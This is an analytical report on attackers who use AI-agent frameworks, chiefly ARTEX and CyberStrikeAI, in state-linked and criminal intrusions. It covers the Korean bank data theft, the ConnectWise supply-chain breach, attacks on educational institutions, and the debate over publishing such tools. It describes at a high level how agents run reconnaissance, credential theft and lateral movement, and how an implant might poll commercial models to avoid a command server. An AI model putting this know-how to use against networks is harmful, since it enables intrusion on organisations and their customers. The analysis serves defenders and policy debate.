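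CrowdStrike's report uses the term "China-nexus", but Meyers went further in linking the group to the Chinese state when he spoke to Kapko of a "nation-state threat actor". He also said that the group tends to focus on sectors and places "that Beijing considers economically or politically important". The targets fit a government's interests, since a criminal would have trouble making money from a Latin American foreign ministry's correspondence. It is still unclear whether the group is a government unit or a contractor.

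On November 3, Bot Mutiny still listed as open questions the names of most compromised organizations and whether any government would confirm the intrusions or attribute them. The victims' silence is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's account, since foreign ministries seldom announce breaches and some may still have been investigating.

Beijing doesn't appear to have responded to the Vapor Panda report specifically, but it had rejected similar accusations earlier in the year. *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, covers the foreign ministry's response in August after the US Justice Department seized internet domains that it tied to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposes and combats hacking in accordance with the law and called the United States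 the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire". In July, Lin had dismissed American and Paraguayan claims about a hacker threat from China, according to Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026).

Both statements came before the ARTEX campaign, so they can't count as a denial of it, but they indicate what a reply would probably look like. Lin's complaint in August that the accusation lacked factual evidence would be partly valid here too, as long as outsiders can't examine the full transcripts.

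Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on November 25, is the closest thing to later support for CrowdStrike's account. It names six groups that have used the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, which Microsoft regards as backed by the Chinese state. This makes it more plausible that a Chinese espionage group would adopt ARTEX, as CrowdStrike had reported a month earlier. But Microsoft uses its own names for groups, and Vapor Panda isn't on the list. Vapor Panda may overlap with Salt Typhoon, because it resembles the group that Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, which Trend Micro has linked to Salt Typhoon. These two partial overlaps don't establish that the groups are identical, and Microsoft's list doesn't confirm the attacks on the ministries or CrowdStrike's count of victims.

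## Other intrusions run with ARTEX

Some other attackers used ARTEX before Vapor Panda began its campaign on October 17. Someone had already used it to steal data from South Korean financial firms, and Storm-0940, the group Microsoft blames for a separate ARTEX campaign, had been using it since about September.

### The South Korean financial institutions

The South Korean attacks ran from late September to early October. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reported on October 5 that they had hit seven financial firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people. The FBI later gave about the same number of people.

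Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers. Two other large banks, KB Kookmin and Hana, reported 119 and 89, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The three banks account for about 25,200 people, so the other four firms must account for roughly 42,000. Lee also lists Yegaram Savings Bank and BNK Busan Bank among the affected lenders.

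The banks have reported the theft of information, not money. Shinhan's stolen data included names, phone numbers, annual income and loan limits. A scammer who knows what people earn and how much they can borrow could call them and convincingly pose as their bank.

The number of victims depends on whether one counts confirmed leaks or targets. Jhoo (2026) reported in *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* that police had confirmed leaks at seven firms by October 9. At least nine banks were targeted, according to *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, but some of them may have lost nothing.

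CrowdStrike based its October 7 report on servers linked to the campaign and records of the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools. The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. In separate sessions, the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with two models from other companies, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Reuters says the attacker asked Claude questions, but Claude Code was running other companies' models at least some of the time, so it isn't clear which model answered.

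These sessions are the best evidence of a financial motive, since a spy working only for a government would not need a buyer. The attacker asked where hackers usually sell stolen Korean data and wanted help finding Korean groups on Telegram that trade in it.

In one session, the attacker asked for a security researcher's résumé and supplied personal details, including an age of 26 and a city in China's Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought the details likely belonged to the attacker. But Lee notes that the person had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about it. The details are worth investigating but don't identify anyone, because somebody inventing a false identity might also ask for a résumé.

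CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a financially motivated Chinese speaker. It didn't attribute the attacks to a named group or suggest a connection to the Chinese government, so its claims were more limited than those in some headlines. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, denied any knowledge of the incidents.

Korean investigators seem to have found ARTEX independently. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reported their discovery of its traces on October 7, apparently hours before CrowdStrike published its report. The police had formally opened their investigation the day before. They identified 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but found that the attacker had used most of them to hide the real source. They also left open whether the attacker was one person or an organized group. On October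 9 they expanded the team from 28 to 43 people, adding specialists in digital forensics and international cooperation.

Lee Eog-won, the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission, told a parliamentary hearing on October 8 that the government's response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas." A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest commercial banks to answer questions later that month.

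The chairman also said that the government was considering loosening its "network separation" rules, which restrict connections between banks' internal systems and the internet. Regulators had been discussing the change since June as a way to let banks find weaknesses faster with outside AI and security services. The argument is reasonable, since a bank can't use a defensive AI service it isn't allowed to connect to. But each outside service also makes the bank depend on another company's security, and within days customers of the American company ConnectWise saw how much harm that dependence can cause.

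### How firmly Microsoft ties Storm-0940 to China

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on October 21, describes Storm-0940 as a group that has stolen data from organizations in many industries since 2021. The group usually guesses passwords or attacks internet-facing software, then sets up lasting access to the victim's cloud accounts, all of which can be done without AI.

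The name Storm-0940 indicates that Microsoft is still working out who these hackers are, because Microsoft uses "Storm" for groups it regards as still developing and gives them a permanent name later. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), no other company is known to track the group under a different name, so outsiders can't compare Microsoft's description of it with a rival's, as they can, at least roughly, for Vapor Panda.

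Microsoft calls the group "China state-aligned", which ordinarily means that its activity fits the interests of the Chinese state. The term is closer to CrowdStrike's "China-nexus" than to "state-sponsored", which Arghire (2026) uses for the same hackers in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*. However, Microsoft's title includes the phrase "nation-state campaign", which suggests state sponsorship.

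Storm-0940 used ARTEX against hundreds of organizations, including governments, weapons makers, chipmakers, law firms and think tanks. Most attempts failed, but Microsoft found that the group had gained high-level, lasting access to cloud accounts at "many organizations", without saying how many. Even a 10% success rate against several hundred organizations would mean dozens of serious break-ins.

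*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) describes a failed password-guessing campaign that lasted four days and ended on October 14. The attackers targeted 327 accounts in eight organizations and got into none of them. They failed to log in more than 151,000 times, with a peak of 2,900 failures a minute.

These numbers show the limits of AI agents more than their abilities. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that nearly 98% of the activity produced lockout responses, which a system gives when it has already locked an account after too many wrong guesses. If that share applies to all 151,000 failures, only about 3,000 attempts tested a password, or around nine per account. An ordinary script can keep guessing passwords for locked accounts just as quickly, and a person watching the results would probably have stopped.

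### One supplier, more than 2,250 tenants

On October 15, the day after the password guessing ended, Storm-0940 turned to ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computer systems. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Each organization using these services has a tenant, a separate area with its own users, mail and files.

A backup service needs permission to read the mail it copies, so each customer gives it standing access to the customer's tenant. The service then signs in by itself, without an employee typing a password. An attacker who steals the service's credentials can use them to enter all of its customers' tenants, and the customers' own login protections do little to stop this.

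The attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to enter the tenants of organizations that had installed the service. Even customers with strong passwords and careful employees could have been exposed. Some may not have known that they depended on ConnectWise, which *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) describes as a maker of software for managed service providers, companies that run computer systems for other businesses. A dentist's office, for example, might hire such a provider and never learn whose backup product the provider uses.

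In its report, Microsoft "assesses" that Storm-0940 was responsible for the ConnectWise compromise, which is a judgment rather than proof. Microsoft matched internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations of the group. Such a match can mislead because attackers sometimes share or rent the same servers. The timing makes a mistake less likely, since the same servers had been used to guess passwords only a day earlier.

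ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, cited Microsoft's analysis and the company's own evidence when he wrote, "It appears that a China state-aligned group was responsible" (AsiaOne, *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China fights hacking and objects to "smears" made in the name of cybersecurity. The FBI's alert lists the compromise among the notable uses of ARTEX, but its summary doesn't identify who was responsible.

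The number of victims is much less certain than the figure of 2,250 suggests, and sources describe what happened to those tenants differently. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* refers to attempted sign-ins. The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" the tenants, which many readers will take to mean that the attackers got into all of them.

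Microsoft hasn't said how many customers the attackers compromised, and it warned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that they read or stole anything. It did find "multiple customer environments" where the agents explored the tenant, changed credentials so that they could return, and altered account privileges. Nobody has published the number of these confirmed serious cases. The 2,250 is best read as the number of tenants that Storm-0940 tried to enter through ConnectWise.

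Microsoft says the group reached these tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". Kapko gives the same rate as the peak of the failed password guessing against eight organizations. Storm-0940 may have reached that rate twice, but it seems more likely that Microsoft combined two stages of the campaign in one sentence. Burke's headline and several others then applied the figure to the ConnectWise breach alone. The difference matters because attackers who hold a supplier's credentials have little need to guess passwords.

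ConnectWise shut down several services on October 17 and began restoring them in phases on October 21. Closing the service's connections stopped new entries, but Rivelo warned that it did "not remove unauthorized access that may have already been established" in individual tenants, so every exposed customer had to search its own tenant for changes. Agents can make such changes in many tenants at once, and cleaning them up may require a separate investigation of each tenant.

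Neither Kapko nor Greig explains how the group first obtained the credentials. Without the credentials, the agents would have had to break into each tenant separately, which they had just tried and failed to do for four days. ARTEX let the group use the stolen credentials quickly and in many places, before ConnectWise could cut them off.

### Which intrusions took less than three hours

The FBI wrote in its alert that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. It cited this as evidence of how much time ARTEX saves, but did not say whose intrusions they were. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) repeated the claim in equally general terms, and a reader could easily assume that it referred to the intrusions at the Korean banks or to ARTEX attacks in general.

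The three-hour figure comes from Microsoft's work on Storm-0940. The alert attaches the same footnote to the sentence containing the figure and to its sentence about ConnectWise. Greig's article on Microsoft's report, published three weeks before the alert, gives the original finding that in multiple instances Storm-0940 took less than three hours to get from initial targeting to privileged access. IntelFusions specifies that the access was to an organization's cloud infrastructure. The figure therefore describes some of Storm-0940's intrusions into cloud systems, not the Korean attacks or Vapor Panda's.

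The coverage doesn't make clear whether the fast intrusions were at ConnectWise customers or at organizations that Storm-0940 attacked directly. If they were at ConnectWise customers, the attackers already had a way in when the three hours began, and the speed would be less impressive. The figure also leaves out the failures, which were the majority. Microsoft's finding, as reported, didn't include a comparable time for Storm-0940's earlier manual attacks, so it doesn't show how many hours ARTEX saved.

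The figure is still worrying for victims. Microsoft pointed out that agents work through nights, weekends and holidays. An intrusion that starts at 2 a.m. on a Sunday could be over by 5 a.m., and many organizations would not look at the alarms until Monday.

### Japan and other reported cases

The Wall Street Journal linked ARTEX to hacks in Japan in October. Greig, who cites the article, describes the victims as financial institutions and wrote in November that the attacks in Japan and South Korea had caused "national scandals in both countries".

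Greig doesn't name the Japanese victims, say how many people were affected or identify an attacker. The FBI's summary lists the Korean attacks and ConnectWise as notable campaigns but doesn't mention Japan. The Japanese cases are therefore weaker evidence of how widely hackers use ARTEX, especially since the person who attacked the Korean banks could have attacked Japanese ones too. The security company Zscaler reported on October 21 that attacks with ARTEX had spread far beyond South Korea to dozens of industries in several countries.

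According to Greig, Amazon's November 13 findings describe "disparate" groups with ties to China using ARTEX for crime. In one operation, the attackers stole keys that give access to paid AI models, then used them to run the agents that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the agents' tokens. Another campaign targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and used live deepfakes, computer-generated video that imitates a person in real time, to get past the exchanges' identity checks.

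### ARTEX as a clue to the attacker

Traces of ARTEX in a network reveal little about who the intruder was. Its users include an apparent data thief in South Korea, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, and people who steal access to AI models. The victim's response depends on the type of intruder. A bank whose customer data is about to go on sale needs to warn those customers quickly, while a defense contractor targeted by spies has to assume that they will try to come back.

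The use of ARTEX is weak evidence even of what language an attacker speaks. CrowdStrike judged that the attacker in the Korean case was probably a Chinese speaker, partly because the attacker used a Chinese-developed tool. That inference was more reasonable on October 7, before the English translation appeared, than it would be now. Two weeks later, Microsoft reported that attackers from various regions were using ARTEX. The Chinese prompts in the Korean case are better evidence of the attacker's language.

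The United States had several disruptions in the days around the FBI's alert, including a Microsoft Outlook outage, problems at banks connected with JPMorgan Chase and a nationwide halt to flights. An FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to any of them.

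## CyberStrikeAI: from open-source project to withdrawal

CyberStrikeAI, the framework in Kaspersky's report, is more than eight months older than ARTEX. A developer who uses the name Ed1s0nZ put CyberStrikeAI on GitHub on November 8, 2025. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in late September 2026 and withdrew the free version two months later.

### What the platform does

Ed1s0nZ wrote CyberStrikeAI in Go. It connects a language model to more than 100 existing security testing tools, according to the project's own description, reproduced in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* by Team Cymru, a security company that monitors internet traffic. These tools do the scanning and probing, but the user doesn't have to know how each one works. *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) says that a user can describe a target in ordinary language and get back a structured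 security report.

The platform divides the work by specialty, with predefined security roles and "skills" for particular kinds of test. In systems like this, a role is usually a set of written instructions to act as a particular kind of specialist, and a skill is a further set that the model reads only when a task requires it. One model can fill every role, so the 44 agents in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) were probably not 44 different models.

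The project's page told users to run CyberStrikeAI only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) recounts that the page also advertised human oversight and a record of the agents' work that a reviewer could replay. A client who has agreed to a test needs such a record to know what the agents touched. Attackers have also used the platform after breaking in. In the attacks on educational institutions that Kaspersky analyzed, the controller also served as the command server for the implants.

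### The developer's ties to the Chinese state

Team Cymru assesses that Ed1s0nZ has "some ties to the Chinese government". Its evidence comes from the developer's activity on GitHub:

- On December 19, 2025, Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, a collection of security tools run by a team at the Chinese company Knownsec. Team Cymru cites published reporting that Knownsec works for the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.
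- On January 5, 2026, Ed1s0nZ's profile gained a mention of a 2024 award from China's national vulnerability database, which rewards people for reporting software flaws. The same ministry oversees the database. Ed1s0nZ later deleted the mention.

These connections are real but weak. Open-source developers often submit their work to collections to find users, so the submission doesn't show that Knownsec ordered or paid for the tool. The award was a second-level individual prize and covered a year before CyberStrikeAI existed. Someone who reports flaws to that database may be giving Chinese intelligence useful information without working for it.

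Team Cymru also grows more certain about the deletion without offering new evidence, first calling it "potentially" an effort to cover up the ties and by the end "an active effort to obscure" them. Ed1s0nZ may have been hiding something, or may have disliked the attention. The developer's other projects don't show which is true. One uses AI models to look for flaws that let users exceed their permissions, and another puts invisible watermarks in documents.

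### Attacks before and after the sale

The first publicly reported attacker to use CyberStrikeAI seems to have spoken Russian, although Team Cymru expected Chinese state-sponsored groups to adopt the tool. In February 2026, Amazon's security researchers described AI-assisted attacks on FortiGate firewalls, which filter traffic between an organization's network and the internet. Amazon shared the address of a server involved in the attacks. Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running on that server and traced traffic from it to FortiGate devices.

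The Hacker News (2026) reported that the suspected Russian speaker had used that address to scan for vulnerable devices automatically and in bulk. According to Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source*, the wider campaign breached hundreds of firewalls. It isn't clear how many of those break-ins CyberStrikeAI carried out, because an attacker can run several programs on one server.

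Team Cymru counted 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between January 20 and February 26. Sixteen were in mainland China, Singapore or Hong Kong, and the FortiGate attacker's address was in Switzerland. Team Cymru reasonably interpreted the count as a sharp rise in use, since it had seen few such addresses around the November release, but most of the 21 could have belonged to testers.

TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, later found an exposed server from which someone had run CyberStrikeAI in October. The operator had carried out what TrendAI calls "validation activity" against at least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The term ordinarily means checking whether suspected weaknesses are real, so these organizations were targeted but are not confirmed victims. The operator had also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

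The same server held a report on each of the 19 targets, in a standard format with an index of the evidence, like the reports a security-testing company sends its clients. These gave the attacker an organized record, and investigators obtained them too because the server was exposed.

Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* covers another intrusion, which reached four accounts on Amazon's cloud service over 16 days. The title highlights a burst of 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. A language model can't make 56 separate decisions that quickly, so it presumably made one, to run an ordinary tool that sent all the requests.

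### The sale to ThreatBook

ThreatBook, founded in 2015, sells information about attackers and software for detecting them, mostly in the Asia-Pacific region. It bought CyberStrikeAI about seven months after the FortiGate attacks became public, so it could have known that the tool had been misused.

ThreatBook said at the time that it would keep the open-source version available and add controls to reduce misuse. It said it would also sell an enterprise edition that ran inside the customer's own network, kept a full record, and had permission controls for every action the agents took.

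The added controls would have done little to stop attackers, because anyone with the source code can delete them or keep using an earlier copy. They are more useful for protecting honest users from accidents, such as an agent that strays outside the network it has permission to test.

According to ThreatBook, users had deployed the platform in more than 2,300 networks. It is unclear how ThreatBook counted them, since users of open-source software don't have to report where they run it. The GitHub figures are easier to check. ThreatBook reported more than 6,600 stars when it announced the purchase. The Hacker News gives more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks, citing a copy of the page archived on October 10. The totals were probably higher by the time ThreatBook removed the project almost seven weeks later.

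### Why ThreatBook withdrew the free version

ThreatBook announced on November 26 that it was discontinuing the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI immediately, and The Hacker News reported the decision on November 30. ThreatBook said it was doing so because attackers worldwide were increasingly using AI testing tools, including this one, which let them strike at "speeds and scale that were recently unimaginable".

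ThreatBook permanently removed the platform and related projects from GitHub and similar sites, and told users to question the safety and reliability of any forks. A closed-source edition with more features replaces the free one. Only "verified enterprises" can get it, as part of ThreatBook's RedAgents product.

The withdrawal came less than eight weeks after news of the purchase and the promise to keep the open version. In between, TrendAI and Kaspersky both published accounts of attacks with the tool, and Italian and Swiss authorities warned of such attacks in the same week as the withdrawal. The attacks gave ThreatBook a good reason to change its mind, but it also had a commercial interest, because the free version competed with the edition it sells. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

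### What the withdrawal can achieve

ThreatBook can't recall the existing copies. DEV.co's software directory lists CyberStrikeAI under the Apache 2.0 license, which is as irrevocable as ARTEX's license. Apache 2.0 is looser, though, because people who modify the code can sell the result without publishing their changes. The Hacker News found independent forks still available on November 30.

The example of ARTEX suggests that withdrawing CyberStrikeAI may not stop its spread. The Hacker News reported that about 90% of ARTEX's known exposed consoles first appeared after its developer removed the tool. People also had longer to copy CyberStrikeAI, which had been public for more than a year, compared with about ten weeks for ARTEX.

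The withdrawal ends official updates, so attackers who want new features have to write them or rely on strangers. Newcomers must also choose among unverified copies, which could be backdoored, as one copy of ARTEX was. These obstacles will mostly affect people with little skill, since an experienced group can inspect the code and maintain its own version.

It is too early to measure the withdrawal's effect. A week after it, on December 3, Waqas (2026) reported in *Microsoft Links Linux Attack at Internet Provider to CyberStrikeAI* that hackers had searched an internet provider's subscriber records within seven minutes of their first command, but the attack may well have happened before the withdrawal.

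Closing the source may not keep the paid edition away from attackers either. Cobalt Strike, a penetration testing tool from 2012, requires a license, yet attackers have widely used pirated versions, as Martin (2026) notes in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after 'AI-driven' security incident*. Vetting customers fails if one of them leaks the software or someone steals it.

The harm to honest testers is more certain. They can download a fork as easily as a criminal can, but a professional can't responsibly run a program of doubtful origin on a client's network. An independent tester or a student may not count as a "verified enterprise". The enterprise edition was also due to be available at first only in mainland China and the rest of Asia-Pacific, according to the schedule Veloso reported.

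Those who do qualify can no longer read the code. ThreatBook itself argued for open code when it launched Flocks, an open-source tool for defenders. It said a buyer could check every line of the agents' behavior before using them on live systems, and called this the "antidote to black-box AI". Flocks is less dangerous to publish because it handles security alerts rather than breaking into networks. But a buyer has even more reason to inspect a program that will attack the buyer's own systems.

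### The dispute over open publication

In a CSO Online article that longform.social reposted, David Shipley of Beauceron Security called it "irresponsible" to publish such a sophisticated and potentially harmful tool as open source. He contrasted CyberStrikeAI with older tools that ethical hackers and researchers could use responsibly. CyberStrikeAI mostly runs older tools, but people using those tools themselves had to know which one to choose and what its output meant. CyberStrikeAI supplies much of that knowledge, so publishing it helps people who previously couldn't have carried out a complex attack.

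Test results from the American contractor Booz Allen support this argument. It asked 18 AI models to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished, according to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. Adding cheap software around the models then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the danger, because the risk increasingly comes from the whole system, including the software and tools around the model. If that is right, an AI company achieves less by restricting its strongest model when anyone can download a framework that makes weaker models nearly as effective.

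However, the same result suggests that withholding one framework does little to stop capable attackers. If a simple framework is enough, a competent group can build its own. Publishing one matters most for attackers who couldn't build it themselves, and nobody knows how many of them there are or how much damage they would do.

Some commentators see less of a break with the past than Shipley does. Hadrian, in *Open source AI is accelerating the weaponization cycle*, places CyberStrikeAI in a long trend of offensive tools becoming easier to package and distribute, and doesn't expect any single tool to transform the threat. SC Media's opinion column *AI didn't reinvent hacking, but tools like CyberStrikeAI sure changed it* argues that the speed of attacks has changed but the kind of attack has not. Neither piece defends publication. Hadrian says open-source release spreads such tools far beyond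 their original developers, which is much of what critics object to.

When ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, its chief executive, Xue Feng, argued that such capabilities shouldn't belong only to criminals, spies and saboteurs, and that defenders needed them too, "levelling the playing field". This is a better argument for giving the tool to defenders than for giving it to everyone, and ThreatBook's closed edition is consistent with it.

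To justify open publication, supporters also have to show that vetting and prices would shut out defenders who need the tool. This is plausible for a school that has no security budget and is unlikely to buy RedAgents but can still be attacked.

The case against publication is strongest before the first release, when a developer can still choose who gets the code. Ed1s0nZ could have given CyberStrikeAI to known testers first and published it later, so that defenders had time to fix their weaknesses. Instead, Ed1s0nZ released it to everyone at once, and the server in the FortiGate attacks was running it within 12 weeks.

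## The attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America

Kaspersky saw attackers use CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries in September and October 2026, around the time ThreatBook was buying the project. Zorz describes the campaign as smaller than Vapor Panda's. Kaspersky's report of November 2 traces a single intrusion and gives a time for almost every stage, including the part the attackers did by hand. CrowdStrike's report mostly lacks this kind of detail.

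### Where the model ran

All the AI in this campaign was on the attackers' side. The implant on the victim's machine only carried out commands and, according to Afriquinfos, never contacted an AI service.

Blocking every AI service at a university's firewall would not have slowed these attackers, because their requests to the model never crossed the university's network. Searching the university's computers for AI software would also have found nothing.

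Methods that catch ordinary intruders still work against these attacks, because the implant has to keep in touch with the attackers' server and the commands it runs have effects that security software can detect. The implant can't choose its own actions, so if a defender cuts its connection to the server, it has no instructions to follow and the model loses access to the network. Attackers who have prepared a second way in may still return.

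Cisco's security research group, Talos, has analyzed CLOSEDQUORUM, an implant designed to operate without anyone directing it (Fetterman, 2026, *The Closed Quorum*). Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, explains that it queries several commercial AI models for its next step, counts their answers as votes and takes the action with the most votes. The attackers therefore don't need their own server to make decisions, so defenders have one less thing to find and block. But the program depends on companies that can refuse its requests, limit them or close the account, and its requests may leave traces on those companies' systems. An unfamiliar program contacting four AI services from a payroll computer would also look unusual to anyone who checked. Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack.

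With CyberStrikeAI, the victim cannot access any such traces. Zorz and Afriquinfos both write that the AI ran on the attackers' server. This could mean that the server hosted the model, or that it hosted only the framework and the model belonged to an outside company. Large models need expensive hardware, so attackers often choose the second arrangement. The victim would see no difference, but an outside company could in principle have noticed the requests and stopped them.

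The arrangement also makes it harder to tell how much of an attack the AI carried out. An implant runs a command the same way whether a model wrote it or a person typed it. In Vapor Panda's case, CrowdStrike could tell which commands came from the model because it had the transcripts from the controller. An investigator working from the victim's side has to infer this from the timing and style of the commands, or from knowing which framework the implant belongs to. Afriquinfos is careful to write that the model "can" select tools and generate commands, which describes what the framework allows.

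### The intrusion, stage by stage

Kaspersky reconstructed more than one incident. In the one with published timings, the attackers first worked by hand, without AI, from a compromised database server, where they gathered information and prepared their tools. After two weeks of no visible activity, they returned and installed the CyberStrikeAI implant.

| Stage | How the attackers did it | Time |
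|---|---|---|
| Entry through a database server | By hand | Unknown |
| First reconnaissance | By hand | About a day |
| Pause | No known activity | Two weeks |
| Setting up the implant and examining the first machine | With the agent | Two minutes |
| Mapping the network | With the agent | About five hours |
| Second pause | No known activity | A few days |
| Lateral movement, password theft and a database export | With the agent | Under an hour |

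The attackers used part of the two-minute setup to make sure they would keep their access. In the last stage they took passwords from several machines. They gained control of domain administrator accounts three to four days after installing the implant.

The attackers took about 18 or 19 days to get from the first reconnaissance to the administrator accounts, but some headlines made the attack sound much faster. ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026) put the data theft at less than 60 minutes, which is accurate only for the last stage, when the attackers exported the database.

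### Where the time went

The agent's known activity totals about six hours, in three periods of two minutes, five hours and less than one hour. That is 6 to 8 percent of the three to four days (72 to 96 hours) between its installation and the loss of the administrator accounts. The remaining 66 to 90 hours are unaccounted for.

An agent can work without breaks. If it had gone straight from one stage to the next, the attackers might have had the administrator accounts on the day they installed the implant. The delay most likely occurred because a person had to decide something first. The operator may have been reading the network map, working on another victim, or off duty. That would fit the design of these frameworks, in which a human chooses the goals.

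If so, the agent saved time within the stages but hardly any between them. Suppose a skilled person would have needed 16 hours for the work that took the agent six. With the same 90 hours of pauses, as in the longer version, the person would have finished after 106 hours and the agent after 96. The agent would have cut the working time by more than half but the length of the intrusion by only about 9 percent.

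The agent may have saved far more of the operator's time, freeing the operator to work on other networks, as in Vapor Panda's campaign. Kaspersky's timings are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they cover one victim and don't show what the operator was doing.

The six hours may also be too low. Investigators see only the activity that their software recorded on the machines where it was installed, and a company may leave details out of a public report. The agent could have been running on the days with no reported activity. If so, people caused less of the delay, and the agent was slower than the published figures suggest.

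The agent's five hours of mapping are hard to compare with the attackers' earlier day of manual reconnaissance on the same network, because the two jobs were different. The first day included preparing tools, and "about a day" may mean five hours of work spread over a day. The attackers also returned with whatever they had learned the first time, which probably made the agent's job easier.

Not all of the agent's times are impressive. A conventional script can set up an implant and describe the machine it is on in less than two minutes. Standard tools for listing a network's users and computers often finish in well under five hours, depending on its size. An agent may be slower because the model has to process each result before generating the next command. The last stage is the best evidence of speed because each step in moving between machines, collecting passwords and finding a database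 worth copying depends on the one before.

The victim would have been better off responding before that last hour. The attackers had been in the network for more than two weeks by then, and for most of that time they moved no faster than intruders did before AI agents existed.

### What Kaspersky's software detected

According to Afriquinfos, Kaspersky's software for monitoring individual computers detected several kinds of malicious behavior, including password theft and the creation of scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks are jobs that a computer starts automatically, for example every night or whenever it is switched on.

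Human intruders have done both for many years, and security software recognizes both by their effects on the computer, regardless of who or what chose the command. This supports the view that an implant without AI is no harder to spot than a conventional one.

Detection did not stop the attackers from obtaining administrator accounts and exporting a database. The software may have raised an alarm that nobody acted on in time, or it may have been set only to record. "Detected" may also refer to what Kaspersky's analysts found in the records afterward. The difference between detecting an attack and stopping it matters especially for the password theft, which in the reconstructed incident was part of a stage that lasted less than an hour. An alarm at that point would have left the institution's staff very little time to respond, and few schools or universities have someone watching for alarms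 around the clock.

### Signs of a Chinese-speaking operator

Kaspersky has three clues about the attackers' language: Chinese comments in scripts, the use of a Chinese online service, and server restarts mostly during business hours.

Comments are notes that programmers leave in code for human readers. They used to be a fairly good clue to a programmer's native language, since few people write notes to themselves in a foreign one. They are a weaker clue now because a language model that writes a script usually writes the comments too. It tends to use the language of its instructions, which may come from the operator or from the framework's developers. CyberStrikeAI's developer is based in China, according to Team Cymru, so Chinese comments could have come from the tool rather than its operator.

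The online service is similarly weak evidence, because anyone can use it and either the operator or the model may have picked it. Its use suggests that someone involved knew the tools Chinese testers use, but that person could again be the developer.

The restarts are better evidence in one respect, because they probably reflect the habits of the person who looked after the server, who seems to have kept something like office hours. However, office hours point to a place only after an investigator has assumed a time zone. The strength of the pattern also depends on the number of restarts, since four out of five would mean much less than 40 out of 50.

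Together, the clues make it reasonable to think that the operators spoke Chinese. But the first two may not be independent, since both could result from choosing a Chinese tool, and the suspected Russian speaker in the FortiGate attacks had also chosen one months earlier.

None of the clues connects the operators to the Chinese state. The headline of Zorz's article calls both campaigns "Chinese-linked", but the article uses the more exact "Chinese-speaking" for the campaign Kaspersky reported.

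### Why Kaspersky named no group

Kaspersky would have needed evidence linking these attacks to earlier ones to name a known group. Vapor Panda left behind evidence of that kind, its BloodAlchemy implant, but CyberStrikeAI is a public framework and, like ARTEX, is poor evidence of who used it.

Agents may also remove some of the evidence investigators have relied on. People who type commands tend to repeat the same spelling mistakes, prefer certain tools and work in a certain order. When a model writes the commands, many of these patterns come from the model. Two unrelated groups using the same framework and model could therefore look alike, and one group could look different after changing models. Investigators would then have to rely more on what people still do themselves, including choosing victims, making the first break-in and maintaining the server. The attackers in this case first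 broke in by hand, so that step may be the most useful part of the intrusion for recognizing them if they appear again.

Leaving the attackers unnamed was therefore sensible. Naming them would have made the report more newsworthy, but other companies and newspapers would have repeated the name with more confidence than the evidence justified.

### Was it the first analysis of its kind?

Read literally, the CNews headline is wrong to call this the first detailed technical analysis of a real AI-automated attack. CrowdStrike had published its account of Vapor Panda four days earlier, with details from the agents' transcripts, and Microsoft had described Storm-0940's use of ARTEX on October 21. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) had covered a financially motivated attacker who used a multi-agent framework.

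Whether other reports count as well depends on how one reads "real" and "automated":

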